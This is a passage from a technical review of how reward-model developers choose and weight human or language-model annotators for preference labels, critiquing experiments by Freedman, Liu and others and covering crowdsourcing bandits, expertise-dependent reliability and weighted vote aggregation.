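ATS earned the highest discounted reward and produced the most accurate estimates of the relevance scores. It asked fewer questions at the start than the fixed schedules, but kept asking occasionally throughout the run. It found the best conference about as often as the 100-step and 200-step schedules. When its professors were assigned at random, ATS recommended all three conferences about equally often and typically failed to find the best one. In a further test, the researchers charged for answers. As prices rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less overall.

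### What could the fixed schedules have learned?

Freedman and colleagues present fixed schedules as representative of current RLHF practice, and ATS's lead over them as evidence for deciding adaptively when to ask. But the schedules rely entirely on the professor with β = 0.01. This professor is right only 51.7% of the time even when comparing application and theory papers, whose 7-point gap is the largest in the example.

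If a schedule used all 1,000 steps to ask this professor about that one pair, its estimate of the gap would have a standard error of 6.3 points, almost as large as the gap. The majority of the answers would favour the wrong type of paper about 13% of the time. For the 3-point gap between application and benchmark papers, the majority would be wrong 32% of the time.

The actual schedules had far fewer answers. Half the exploration steps go to recommendations, so a 200-step schedule collects about 100 answers, or 33 for each of the three pairs. The standard error of each gap is then about 35 points. The paper's pseudocode uses even fewer answers, because it draws a professor at random for each question but keeps only the answers from the professor with β = 0.01. That leaves about 11 answers per pair and a standard error of 60 points, compared with a difference of 7 points between the best and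 worst papers.

With so little information, the schedules should have picked a conference almost at random, yet Freedman and colleagues report that the schedules picked the best one about twice as often as random recommendations did. The stated β cannot explain this. One possible cause is that the first conference is the best one in every task by design. If a professor's few answers about a pair all agree, the estimated gap is infinite, and a program that defaults to the first conference in such cases would appear to have learned something. If the schedules used better answers than the paper describes, the comparison would be fairer than it appears.

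The scoring also penalizes long exploration because, with γ = 0.99, the first 200 steps carry 87% of the total weight. On the example task, always recommending ICLR would score 660 points, and recommending conferences at random would score 513. A 50-step schedule would score only about 501 even with perfect learning, because it scores nothing on half of its early steps. A 200-step schedule would score about 311.

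A better fixed schedule is easy to construct. The professor with β = 50 can establish the order of the three types with one answer per pair. A schedule that asked this professor six questions, recommended each conference ten times, and then recommended only ICLR would score about 585. Without a comparison to such a schedule, the experiment can't separate the benefit of deciding when to ask from the benefit of having a competent professor to ask.

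Comparing ATS with the version that picks professors at random is fairer, because both use the same planner and the same pool. But two of the three professors are useless in practice, so the test mainly shows that a system should avoid annotators who answer at random. Always asking the professor with the highest β would also achieve that, but the experiment didn't test this rule. It is also unclear why the random version did so badly. Averaged over the three professors, an answer is right about two-thirds of the time, so the majority of 25 answers about a pair would be right about 96% of the time, and a thousand steps leave plenty of room to ask that often. The planner may have undervalued the questions or modelled the average professor poorly.

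ATS's accurate relevance scores can't have come from the noisy professor's mistakes either, because measuring a gap to within 1 point would take 40,000 of that professor's answers. The scores must come mostly from the order given by the accurate professor, combined with the list of possible rewards the system starts with.

### Testing vaccines

In Freedman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, the annotators are a survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. The items are symptoms, with no symptoms worth 8 points, a cough 3 and a fever 0.5. The options are vaccine A, which averages 7.5 points per patient, vaccine B (5.75) and no vaccine (5.0). The researchers used published median prices for the antigen and PCR tests, and priced the survey as ten minutes at the US minimum wage.

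| Test | Price | Cost in points | Accuracy used to set β | Accuracy on cough against fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.006 | 59% | 71% |
| Antigen test | $42 | 0.21 | 79% | 96% |
| PCR test | $62 | 0.31 | 93% | 99.8% |

The last column is higher because the gap here is 2.5 points, another effect of the mismatched scales noted earlier.

ATS identified vaccine A as the best with far fewer tests than the fixed schedules, which also identified it. Assigning the options at random, without testing, earned slightly more reward than ATS but never revealed which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues conclude that only ATS achieved both aims of the trial, finding the best vaccine and limiting infections along the way. However, ATS was built to maximize reward, and it lost more reward through testing than it gained from what it learned. A substantial gain was possible, since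 random assignment averages about 6.1 points a step and vaccine A averages 7.5. If finding the best vaccine has value beyond the trial, that value should be part of the objective.

The case is also a weak test of how to trade price against accuracy. A PCR test costs 0.31 points, but the step it uses up could have earned 5 to 7.5. Choosing the cheap survey instead saves only 0.3 points, so the system should nearly always choose the accurate test. The researchers report multiplying dollar prices by 0.05, but the costs they list correspond to 0.005. At the higher rate, a PCR test would cost 3.1 points and the choice would be much less obvious. The simulated tests also compare two symptoms, which no real test does. A real trial would pay to learn whether a particular patient is infected.

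### Limits of scale

ATS works with a finite list of possible rewards and probabilities, which grows quickly. With ten possible rewards for each of three types of paper, and each conference's mix varying in steps of 20%, there are about 9 million possible states. A fourth type of paper raises that to 1.8 billion. POMCPOW tracks a sample of states instead of going through the whole list, but Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still limited to small problems.

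For a chatbot's reward model, the system would again need an approximate belief, and Freedman and colleagues call this a significant engineering challenge. They also chose tasks in which learning the rewards is harder than acting on them. But training a language model is difficult even when the rewards are known, and a planner would have to predict how each new label would change the trained model. Freedman and colleagues expect the framework to be useful at larger scales mainly as a guide to simpler rules.

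### Answers that make an estimate worse

If the system in the hidden utility bandit has the correct β values, an answer can be useless, but it can't make the system's decisions worse on average. For example, the system gives no weight to an annotator who answers at random. If it gives answers too much weight, they can make its decisions worse, and some aren't worth having even at no cost.

Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate when this happens in a related problem. They want to estimate how well a new decision rule would perform, using records of what happened under an old one. Where the records are thin, an annotator such as a clinician can guess how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. The method averages these guesses with the real outcomes, giving each the same weight. Considering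 one treatment in isolation, the first guess does no harm if

bias² ≤ η × ((n + 1)σ²/n − Δ).

Here n is the number of real outcomes already recorded for that treatment, σ² is their variance, Δ is the extra variance in the annotator's guesses, and η is how often the old rule chose another treatment. With n = 4, σ² = 1, Δ = 0 and η = 0.5, an annotator whose guesses are biased by up to 0.79 points is worth asking. If Δ is 1.25 or more and the other values stay the same, no biased annotator is worth asking. After the first guess, more guesses may keep helping, help up to a certain number, help only in a large batch, or never help.

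Xiang and colleagues used these calculations to divide a budget among several sources. Compared with using no annotations, this reduced the estimate's mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinical task and by 11% in an education task with language models as annotators. These results are for evaluation, not reward models, but ordinary reward-model training also gives every label the same weight, so it may well have a similar threshold.

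### Spending a fixed budget on unknown workers

ATS assumes that the developer already knows every β. Freedman and colleagues note that the system could treat β as part of the hidden state and learn it along the way, but this would make the problem harder to solve. Older research on crowdsourcing more realistically assumes that an employer has a fixed budget and a pool of workers whose reliability is unknown.

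Tran-Thanh, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient crowdsourcing of unknown experts using bounded multi-armed bandits*, studied oDesk, a site for hiring freelancers. More than 96% of its registered workers had no significant work history there, and prices for web design ranged from $5 to over $200 an hour. Each worker could also take on only so many hours. Their algorithm, called bounded ε-first, has two stages:

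1. Spend a share ε of the budget B giving the same amount of trial work to each of a wide range of workers, and estimate each one's average quality.
2. Spend the rest on the workers with the best estimated quality for their price, moving to the next worker when one runs out of hours.

With high probability, the algorithm's total loss compared with an employer who knew everyone's quality from the start grows no faster than B^(2/3), where B is the budget. If the budget is eight times larger, this limit is only four times larger, so the limit on loss per dollar halves. On data from real oDesk projects, the algorithm typically achieved about 90% of what the fully informed employer would, and it outperformed existing methods by up to 300%.

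A developer can't judge a preference comparison by inspecting it, as an employer can with a finished website. To use the algorithm, the developer would have to score the trial work with test items, expert checks or agreement between annotators. Trial work is also expensive if people who are obviously guessing continue to receive it at the same rate.

### Why rarely used annotators need checking

Stopping the trials early and always asking whoever has the best record so far saves money, but it can permanently exclude good annotators. If an annotator looks worse than they are because of bad luck, the developer will stop asking them and never discover the mistake. The developer will discover the opposite mistake, because they will keep asking an annotator who looks better than they are. An annotator who is right 85% of the time has a 5% chance of getting six or fewer of ten trial items right,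 so in a pool of a hundred such people, about five would be rejected permanently for bad luck.

*Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2009) presents IEThresh, an algorithm that keeps using annotators only while there is a reasonable chance that they are good. It calculates a confidence interval for each annotator's reliability and drops those whose upper limit is too low. Suppose one annotator has been right on 80 of 100 items and another on 6 of 10. The upper limits of their 95% intervals are about 88% and 90%, so the second annotator still gets work despite the worse record. If that annotator's score is still 60% after 100 items, the upper limit falls to 70% and the algorithm can safely drop them.

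To reach a given accuracy on datasets such as one for classifying mushrooms, Donmez and colleagues' method, IEThresh, needed less than half as many labels as asking every annotator, and less than a third as many as choosing annotators at random. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2015) argues that IEThresh is less practical for someone with a set amount to spend, because it does not fix the budget in advance.

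Developers have to keep checking even the annotators they prefer, and those who measure reliability by agreement need items with more than one label to do so. *Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) describes an algorithm that selects the cheapest group of language models whose combined vote should be reliable enough. When the group has only one member, the algorithm doesn't update that member's record, because a lone labeller always agrees with the result. A developer who has settled on one trusted annotator therefore has to pay for a second opinion now and then to learn whether that annotator is still reliable.

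Such checks matter for fairness as well as accuracy. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to ask some groups of people too rarely. If the system never revisits those estimates, the people it leaves out can't give the answers that would correct them.

Some crowdsourcing research deals directly with comparisons. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* chooses the annotator and the pair together while learning how good each annotator is. It tests annotators on pairs whose order is already nearly certain, and improves the ranking by asking about uncertain ones. A test therefore adds almost nothing to the ranking, and the developer has to count it as a cost of finding out whom to trust. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) likewise divides a limited budget among pairs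 of differing difficulty and workers of differing reliability. Because these ranking methods already chose whom to ask, Freedman and colleagues' description of annotator selection as a new problem with no existing solutions is fair only for their combination of asking and acting. The ranking methods would also have been stronger baselines for ATS than a schedule that relies on a professor with β = 0.01.

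## How should comparisons be assigned when expertise varies by subject?

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) named the problem of annotators whose reliability varies by subject, such as a doctor who knows medicine better than tax law. If reliability depends on both the person and the comparison, a developer has to learn who is good at what while also learning the reward. Some annotators already specialize. For its summarization project, OpenAI trained different annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts and of CNN articles.

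### Annotators who know part of a task

Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated annotators who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. Each annotator has a speciality, and their β falls away from it in a bell curve:

β = exp(−‖b(g − c)‖²)

Here g describes the two clips by some feature of the robot's state, c is the centre of the annotator's speciality, and b sets how narrow the speciality is. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, without which β would rise with distance.) β is 1 at the centre and close to 0 far from it. The researchers spaced four annotators evenly and made their specialities wide enough that at least one annotator could always judge two similar clips reliably.

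A comparison between two clips from different specialities is harder to assign, because g covers both specialities and nobody has a high β for the combination. This should be rarer with chatbots, where both answers respond to the same question. But if a patient asks whether the cost of a home treatment is tax-deductible, neither a doctor nor an accountant is a reliable judge of the whole answer.

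Daniels-Koch and Freedman ran the test with PEBBLE, then a leading method for training simulated robots from comparisons. They compared its basic form, which sent each comparison to a random annotator, with a version that sent it to the annotator with the highest β for that comparison. They also varied how PEBBLE chose the clips. Disagreement sampling picks clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Similarity sampling picks clips that resemble each other, so that one specialist can judge both. Hybrid sampling combines the two. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

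| Annotator | Choice of clips | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the expert raised the walking score more than threefold, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. The balancing score nearly doubled, but those runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. The paper calls both improvements significant, which seems too strong for balancing. Five runs are also too few to distinguish between the three ways of choosing clips.

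These scores show what a developer could gain by already knowing everyone's expertise, because the algorithm read each β directly from the simulation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that β can't be read directly from real people. They propose inferring expertise from how much a person's answers to similar comparisons vary, or training a network to predict it alongside the reward model. However, they say their preliminary work suggests the problem is hard.

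### A β for each subject

Liu and colleagues, the statisticians who estimated β from the PRISM ratings, replace the bell curve with a table that gives each annotator a separate β for each subject. In their dual active learning method, first posted in 2024 and since revised, the developer sorts prompts into subjects and uses the table to choose the comparison and the annotator together. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes similar earlier models for classification labels, which estimate expertise for each combination of annotator and topic.

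As in the restaurant example, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Here the features come from a language model with its last layer removed, which turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers. If z is the difference between the two answers' features and θ is the vector of unknown weights, the reward gap is Δ = θ·z. The annotator follows the Boltzmann model with their β for the prompt's subject.

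### Shrinking the ellipsoid

After collecting some labels, the developer has an estimate of θ and a region around it that probably contains the true weights. The region is an ellipse for two weights and an ellipsoid for more. Its shape depends on the Fisher information, which for several unknowns is a matrix, H. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the labels have measured well and long in the others, and its volume is proportional to 1/√det(H). A D-optimal design (D for determinant) is the set of questions that maximizes det(H) and so minimizes the ellipsoid's volume.

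Suppose there are only two weights, for correctness and style, and the labels so far provide 40 units of information about correctness and 10 about style. The determinant is 40 × 10 = 400. Five more units about correctness would raise it to 45 × 10 = 450 and shrink the ellipse by 6%, while five more about style would raise it to 40 × 15 = 600 and shrink the ellipse by 18%. Because the determinant multiplies the information in different directions, maximising it favours questions about whatever the developer knows least.

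The algorithm applies this criterion one label at a time:

1. Collect a small starting set of labels, spread over subjects and annotators, and fit θ to them.
2. For every available pair and every annotator, calculate how much information that annotator's answer would add to H if the current estimate of θ were correct.
3. Choose the combination that gives the largest determinant, breaking ties at random.
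4. Ask that annotator to judge that pair.
5. Refit θ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood, using the β that belongs to each answer, and recalculate H.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the label budget runs out.

Step 5 uses each annotator's own β to avoid the distortion described earlier, in which a reward model overrates the subjects assigned to the most reliable annotators.

### The score for one pair and one annotator

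Calculating a large determinant for every combination would be very slow, but step 2 simplifies to a single number. One answer adds w·zzᵀ to H, where w = β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)) is the information it gives about the gap and Δ is the current estimate. To see what this does to the determinant, write

H + w·zzᵀ = H^½ (I + w·uuᵀ) H^½, with u = H^(−½)z.

The matrix in brackets stretches space by 1 + w·uᵀu in the direction of u and leaves every other direction unchanged, so its determinant is 1 + w·uᵀu. Since uᵀu = zᵀH⁻¹z,

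det(H + w·zzᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + w·zᵀH⁻¹z).

H is the same for every combination at a given step, so the best combination is the one with the highest score:

β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)) · zᵀH⁻¹z.

The last factor, zᵀH⁻¹z, is the variance of the developer's current estimate of the gap and doesn't depend on who answers. Once the pair is fixed, the choice of annotator therefore depends only on β and the estimated gap. The best annotator is the one whose β brings βΔ closest to about 2.4, where the information formula peaks.

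For example, give the doctor a β of 4 on medicine and 1 on tax, and an accountant a β of 0.5 on medicine and 3 on tax. Three pairs are available:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Variance of the estimate | Doctor's score | Accountant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, close | 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| Medicine, lopsided | 3 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| Tax, close | 0.5 | 2 | 0.47 | 2.68 |

The algorithm first sends the tax pair to the accountant. That answer reduces the variance of the gap from 2 to 2/(1 + 2.68), about 0.54, and the accountant's score on the same pair falls to 0.73. If the medical estimates haven't changed, the algorithm next sends the close medical pair to the doctor. The accountant scores higher than the doctor on the lopsided medical pair because the doctor's answer is too predictable.

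Liu and colleagues overstate their theorem when they conclude from this effect that developers shouldn't send legal questions only to lawyers because people from other fields can offer valuable insights. In the model, everybody judges the same reward, so a non-lawyer adds no new perspective on a legal answer. Non-lawyers are more useful only for measuring the size of a gap between answers that a lawyer finds obvious. When two legal answers are close, the lawyer is still the better choice under the model.

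The score also shows why the pair and the annotator should be chosen together. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) distinguishes sequential selection, which takes a query and ranks annotators for it, from joint selection, which often multiplies the query's usefulness by the annotator's performance. The D-optimal score is also a product, but its annotator factor changes with the gap. A developer who picked the most uncertain pair and then looked for an annotator would take the lopsided medical pair and get a score of 0.15 instead of 2.68. Finding the best annotator for each pair before comparing the pairs gives the same result as a full joint search.

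The rule doesn't account for prices or workloads, so it could send every close medical question to one doctor. The published pseudocode also never removes a pair after someone has judged it. If the same combination of pair and annotator kept the highest score, the algorithm would assign that pair to the same person again and count the new answer as independent evidence.

### What the theory guarantees

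Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, their method reaches the smallest possible ellipsoid. As expected, this is no larger than the ellipsoid from choosing only the pairs or only the annotators, since an algorithm that chooses both could make the same choices as either of the others. The proof assumes that the developer knows every β and that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

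The developer can also use the ellipsoid when training a policy. A policy trained on the estimated weights alone may choose an answer that looks good only because the data contain little information about it. Liu and colleagues therefore rate each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any weights inside the ellipsoid. In a small demonstration, they left the best of four actions out of the data, and the loss of the policy trained on the estimated weights alone stayed the same however many labels it had. They prove that the loss of a policy chosen by their method shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

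*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier D-optimal pair-selection methods because their guarantees mostly concern the worst case and don't adapt to how difficult the problem is. Dual active learning adapts a little more because it uses the estimated gaps, but it is still designed to measure every weight, including ones that may rarely decide which answer is better. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that any poorly measured weight can lead to a wrong ranking.

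### The simulation

The main simulation has 20 annotators and five subjects, with every β drawn at random between 0 and 2. The algorithms collect 1,000 labels from 10,000 candidate pairs to estimate five weights. Liu and colleagues tested their method with each half switched off, and also tested two existing ways of choosing pairs. Active preference optimization (APO) selects uncertain pairs, and the linear approximation is a D-optimal design that leaves out how the reward gap affects information. Both used randomly chosen annotators.

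| What the algorithm chooses | Error in the weights | Generalized variance (×10⁻¹¹) | Random labels worth one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.25 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 41 | 5.4 |
| Pairs only, linear approximation | 1.84 | 463 | 3.3 |
| Pairs only, APO | 1.99 | 282 | 3.7 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 2,571 | 2.4 |
| Nothing (random) | 3.30 | 190,035 | 1 |

Generalized variance, the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix, is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid. With five weights, doubling the number of labels divides it by 32, so the ratio of 34,000 between the bottom and top rows corresponds to a much smaller ratio in labels. The last column converts the ratios into numbers of labels. It shows that 1,000 labels from joint selection reduce generalized variance as much as about 8,100 random ones. Most of the gain comes from choosing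 pairs. Choosing annotators multiplies the effective number of labels by 2.4 by itself, but by only 1.5 when pairs are also chosen.

The errors are harder to interpret, and the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the values. Liu and colleagues define the errors as the average distance between the estimated and true weights. The true weights are all ½ or −½, so guessing zero for every weight would give an error of only 1.12, less than the error of any method in the table. The generalized variances imply distances of roughly 0.2 for joint selection and 0.6 for random selection, so the errors are probably on some other scale.

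It is also unclear whether the simulation tests anything beyond asking the best person in each subject. The gap between the two options, Δ, averages about 0.26 and can't exceed 1.55. With β capped at 2, βΔ stays below 2.4 on virtually every pair, so the most informative annotator is almost always the one with the highest β. On close pairs, the best of 20 annotators gives about 2.7 times as much information as a random one, which would account for the whole 2.4-fold gain from choosing annotators. Liu and colleagues say their experiments confirm the advantage over always asking the most rational annotator, but they did not test that rule.

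A related test has the same problem. The trained policy improved when the researchers drew β from the range 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1. They credit the wider range of annotators, but the change also tripled the highest possible β, making the best annotators more rational.

Updating after every label took 1,001 seconds per run, so Liu and colleagues also tried selecting the 50 or 100 highest-scoring combinations at once, which cut the time to 28 and 18 seconds. The error of joint selection rose slightly, to 1.29 and 1.35. In batches of 50, choosing only the pairs did almost as well, with an error of 1.34. Random selection had errors of 3.30, 2.96 and 3.32 in the three conditions, and because batch size can't affect it, this variation gives an idea of the noise.

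Selecting all the top-scoring assignments at once may also fill a batch with near-copies of one question, or with the same question for several annotators. The information an answer adds to H depends on the pair, the annotator and the current estimate of θ, but not on the answer itself. A developer could therefore avoid some of this duplication by updating H after selecting each assignment, without waiting for the label.

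### Did real people give the PRISM labels?

Liu and colleagues then applied the method to PRISM, using the 42,306 comparisons, 14 annotator groups and 22 topics described earlier. They held back a fifth of the comparisons for testing and let each algorithm collect 5,000 labels from the rest. The reward model applied 3,072 weights to features from the language model Gemma-7b-it.

An algorithm that chooses annotators needs an answer from whomever it chooses, which PRISM can't provide. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants each wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers to each. Each comparison was therefore judged only by the person who wrote the prompt, so the dataset has no label if the algorithm assigns that comparison to another group.

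Liu and colleagues do not say explicitly where the 5,000 labels came from. They write that the preferences follow the probability distribution in their model, which suggests that they simulated the labels from the fitted β and reward values. Their results also suggest this, because they differ between random selection and a method that draws a pair at random and then chooses an annotator. If the algorithms could use only recorded labels, that method would have just one group to choose from and would be the same as random selection. The researchers may instead have reused the original participant's answer and attached the selected group's β to it, but then the algorithm would be choosing how to interpret a label, not whom to ask.

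If the labels were simulated, PRISM supplies realistic prompts, answers and estimates of β, but the annotators fit the algorithm's assumptions exactly. They follow the Boltzmann model and share one reward, and the algorithm is given the β values used to generate their labels. The test comparisons still use real ratings, so the experiment can show that the method recovers a useful reward model from few labels under these conditions. Showing that one group of people gives better labels than another on a question about job interviews would require several people to judge the same pairs, as they did in MultiPref, where an algorithm could at least choose among four recorded labels.

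The budget of 5,000 also leaves out the preference labels that Liu and colleagues used to fit β before selection began. Fitting β produces an estimate of the reward too, so a developer who followed the same steps would have a reward model before asking the first question. The method would save labels only if old data could supply β values for a new project with the same annotators.

Every choice in this experiment is between groups of about a hundred people, so a developer would still have to decide whom in the group to ask. The subjects are also broad. When Kirk and colleagues grouped PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics, 30% of the prompts fitted none of them. They also steered participants towards controversial subjects such as abortion and religion, where a low β may reflect a different opinion rather than a lack of expertise.

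### Results on PRISM

Liu and colleagues report that joint selection reached the highest accuracy on the held-out comparisons, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. On RewardBench's three sets of general chatbot answers, reward models trained using joint selection in batches of 50 scored 0.91, 0.91 and 0.81, compared with 0.79, 0.85 and 0.68 for random selection.

The reward models did little better than chance on coding items. Joint selection scored between 0.56 and 0.63 across six programming languages and both batch sizes, while random selection scored between 0.53 and 0.60. Random selection did better on Go in batches of 100. However well the annotators are chosen, PRISM is a poor source for learning to judge code, because it concentrates on values and controversies and instructed the chatbots to keep their answers to 50 words.

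Five thousand labels are also few for 3,072 weights, at about 1.6 labels per weight. With fewer labels than weights, some directions are unmeasured and the ellipsoid is infinitely long. Liu and colleagues handle this by adding a small artificial amount of information in every direction, which fades as labels accumulate. The proof that their method reaches the smallest possible ellipsoid assumes far more labels than weights, so little can be concluded from it about this case. In their simulations, the trained policy lost more reward as the number of weights grew from 3 to 10.

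The most practical test used best-of-N selection. For each PRISM question, the reward model picked one of the two to four answers, and the researchers looked up the original participant's rating of that answer, from 1 to 100.

| What the algorithm chose during training | Average rating, batches of 50 | Average rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
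| Nothing (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| Pairs only, linear approximation | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Pairs only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Pairs only, APO | 66.19 | 66.12 |

Joint selection did best at both batch sizes, but in batches of 100, choosing only the annotators did slightly worse than choosing both annotators and pairs at random (69.11 against 69.27). Choosing only the pairs did worse than random selection at both batch sizes, although it had provided most of the benefit in the simulation. The two kinds of selection might help only in combination, but nothing in the theory implies that either would do harm alone.

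Chance may explain some of this. Random selection scored 0.57 points higher in batches of 100 than in batches of 50, though batch size shouldn't affect it. Joint selection's lead over random selection in batches of 100 was smaller, at 0.51 points. Liu and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.003 for this lead, but the unexplained 0.57-point difference suggests that the calculation misses a source of variation. The tables also don't include the rating a reward model would get by picking answers at random, or by always picking the participant's favourite, so it is hard to tell whether half a point is a large share of the possible improvement.

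*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports a similar problem with query selection. When crowdsourced labels replaced simulated ones, none of the methods tested did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones.

### Language models as annotators

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used three language models as annotators (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and glm-4-9b-chat), so the algorithm could ask any annotator about any pair. The models labelled comparisons from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Each dataset supplied 32,000 training pairs, sorted into five subjects, and the budget was 5,000 labels. Joint selection again produced the most accurate reward models. Each run took about six hours on one graphics processor with batches of 50, and 2.7 hours with batches of 100.

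This is a fairer test of choosing annotators than PRISM, because choosing a different annotator could produce a different answer. But the researchers required each model's five β values to add up to 10. A model that was best at every subject would still have an average β of 2, so the algorithm could learn which subjects suited each model but not which model was best overall. The researchers didn't need this constraint to fix the scale, because they had already estimated the reward from the original labels and held it constant while fitting β. Without the constraint, the experiment could have shown whether matching annotators to subjects is any better than sending every comparison to the strongest model.

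## What can be done with labels already collected?

After labelling ends, a developer can still decide how much each label counts, though it is too late to choose who provides them. The developer can make this adjustment in the reward model's penalty, in the vote that combines several labels into one, or by weighting each training example.

### A separate β for each annotator

If the developer knows who gave each label, the penalty can include that annotator's β and becomes −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)). Each label then pushes the two scores apart with strength β(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reward model gave to that annotator making that choice.

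| Annotator | Push if the model scores the answers equally | Push if the label agrees with a gap of 1 | Push if the label contradicts a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, β = 4 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 3.93 |
| Careful layperson, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Hurried worker, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The doctor's label counts nearly 13 times as much as the hurried worker's when it contradicts the reward model, but less than the worker's when it agrees, because the model had already predicted that label.

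The idea comes from research on ranking. Crowd-BT, the model in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, fitted annotator quality and a ranking together from pairwise votes in 2013. It assumes that annotator k prefers the first item with probability

η_k σ(Δ) + (1 − η_k) σ(−Δ),

where η_k is the chance that the annotator reports a preference faithfully instead of reversing it. This is the earlier formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate for each person. It therefore suits annotators who lapse, while a separate β suits annotators who confuse close answers. The difference matters most on obvious pairs. If the reward model scores one answer 5 points higher and the doctor clicks on the other by accident, the β penalty pushes back with a strength of almost 4. Crowd-BT with η = 0.9 pushes with a strength of 0.05, because it puts the label down to a mistake.

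Sparse data can make Crowd-BT's scores unstable. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes Crowd-BT's remedy, which adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by a perfect annotator. The paper's own model, FactorBT, also lets an annotator's answer depend on an irrelevant feature, such as an item's position on the screen. This helps separate a habit of choosing the first answer from poor judgement.

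Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit a β between −1 and 1 for each annotator. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between updating the β values with the rewards held fixed and updating the rewards with the β values held fixed. Each new β is

β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where d is the current gap between the item that the annotator chose and the one they rejected, and κ is a factor of at most ¼ that shrinks on lopsided pairs. For someone who answers at random, positive and negative gaps cancel and β falls towards zero. For someone who usually picks the worse item, β becomes negative, and the model reads their answers in reverse.

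The gains on real data were small. One dataset has 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two people in photographs is older. A ranking model that didn't account for who gave each label ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and BoRaEM ordered 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs, which left less to correct. On 11,763 judgements of reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6% with BoRaEM and 70.0% with Crowd-BT. The advantage became much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, to the photograph data. They also note that Crowd-BT, unlike BoRaEM, needs items with known answers to set its starting values.

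These methods rank a fixed list of items, but a reward model has to score new answers. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) jointly fit a neural reward model and a positive or negative β for each annotator. No two annotators in their experiments judged the same pair, but the shared reward model connects their labels because training it on one annotator's labels changes its predictions of the others'.

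A fully reversed solution fits the labels as well as the correct one, as with the Dawid–Skene method. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model at zero so that the majority of annotators sets its initial direction. With three reliable simulated annotators and one who gave reversed answers, all 200 runs reached the correct solution, compared with only 36% when the model started from large random values. With one reliable annotator and three who gave reversed answers, starting at zero led to the wrong solution every time.

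A shared reward model cannot entirely replace overlap between annotators. If the doctor judged only medical pairs and nobody else judged those pairs, a developer could not separate the doctor's β from the sizes of the medical reward gaps. A developer who assigns work by expertise and plans to fit β values later should therefore have several annotators judge some of the same pairs.

### How much should each vote count?

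When several people judge the same pair, the developer can combine their votes before training. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose answer B. Assuming they err independently, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The votes therefore favour A by four to one, even though B has the majority.

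Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote. An annotator with accuracy p gets the weight

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the log-odds of being correct. The weights are 2.20 for the first annotator and 0.41 for each of the others, so A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. It would take six annotators at 60% to outvote the one at 90%. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this rule is optimal when the accuracies are known and the errors independent.

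Weights proportional to accuracy give the wrong result here, because B would win by 1.2 to 0.9. They also give an annotator who guesses at random a weight of 0.5, more than half the weight of the best annotator. The log-odds rule gives that annotator zero weight and gives anyone who does worse than chance a negative weight.

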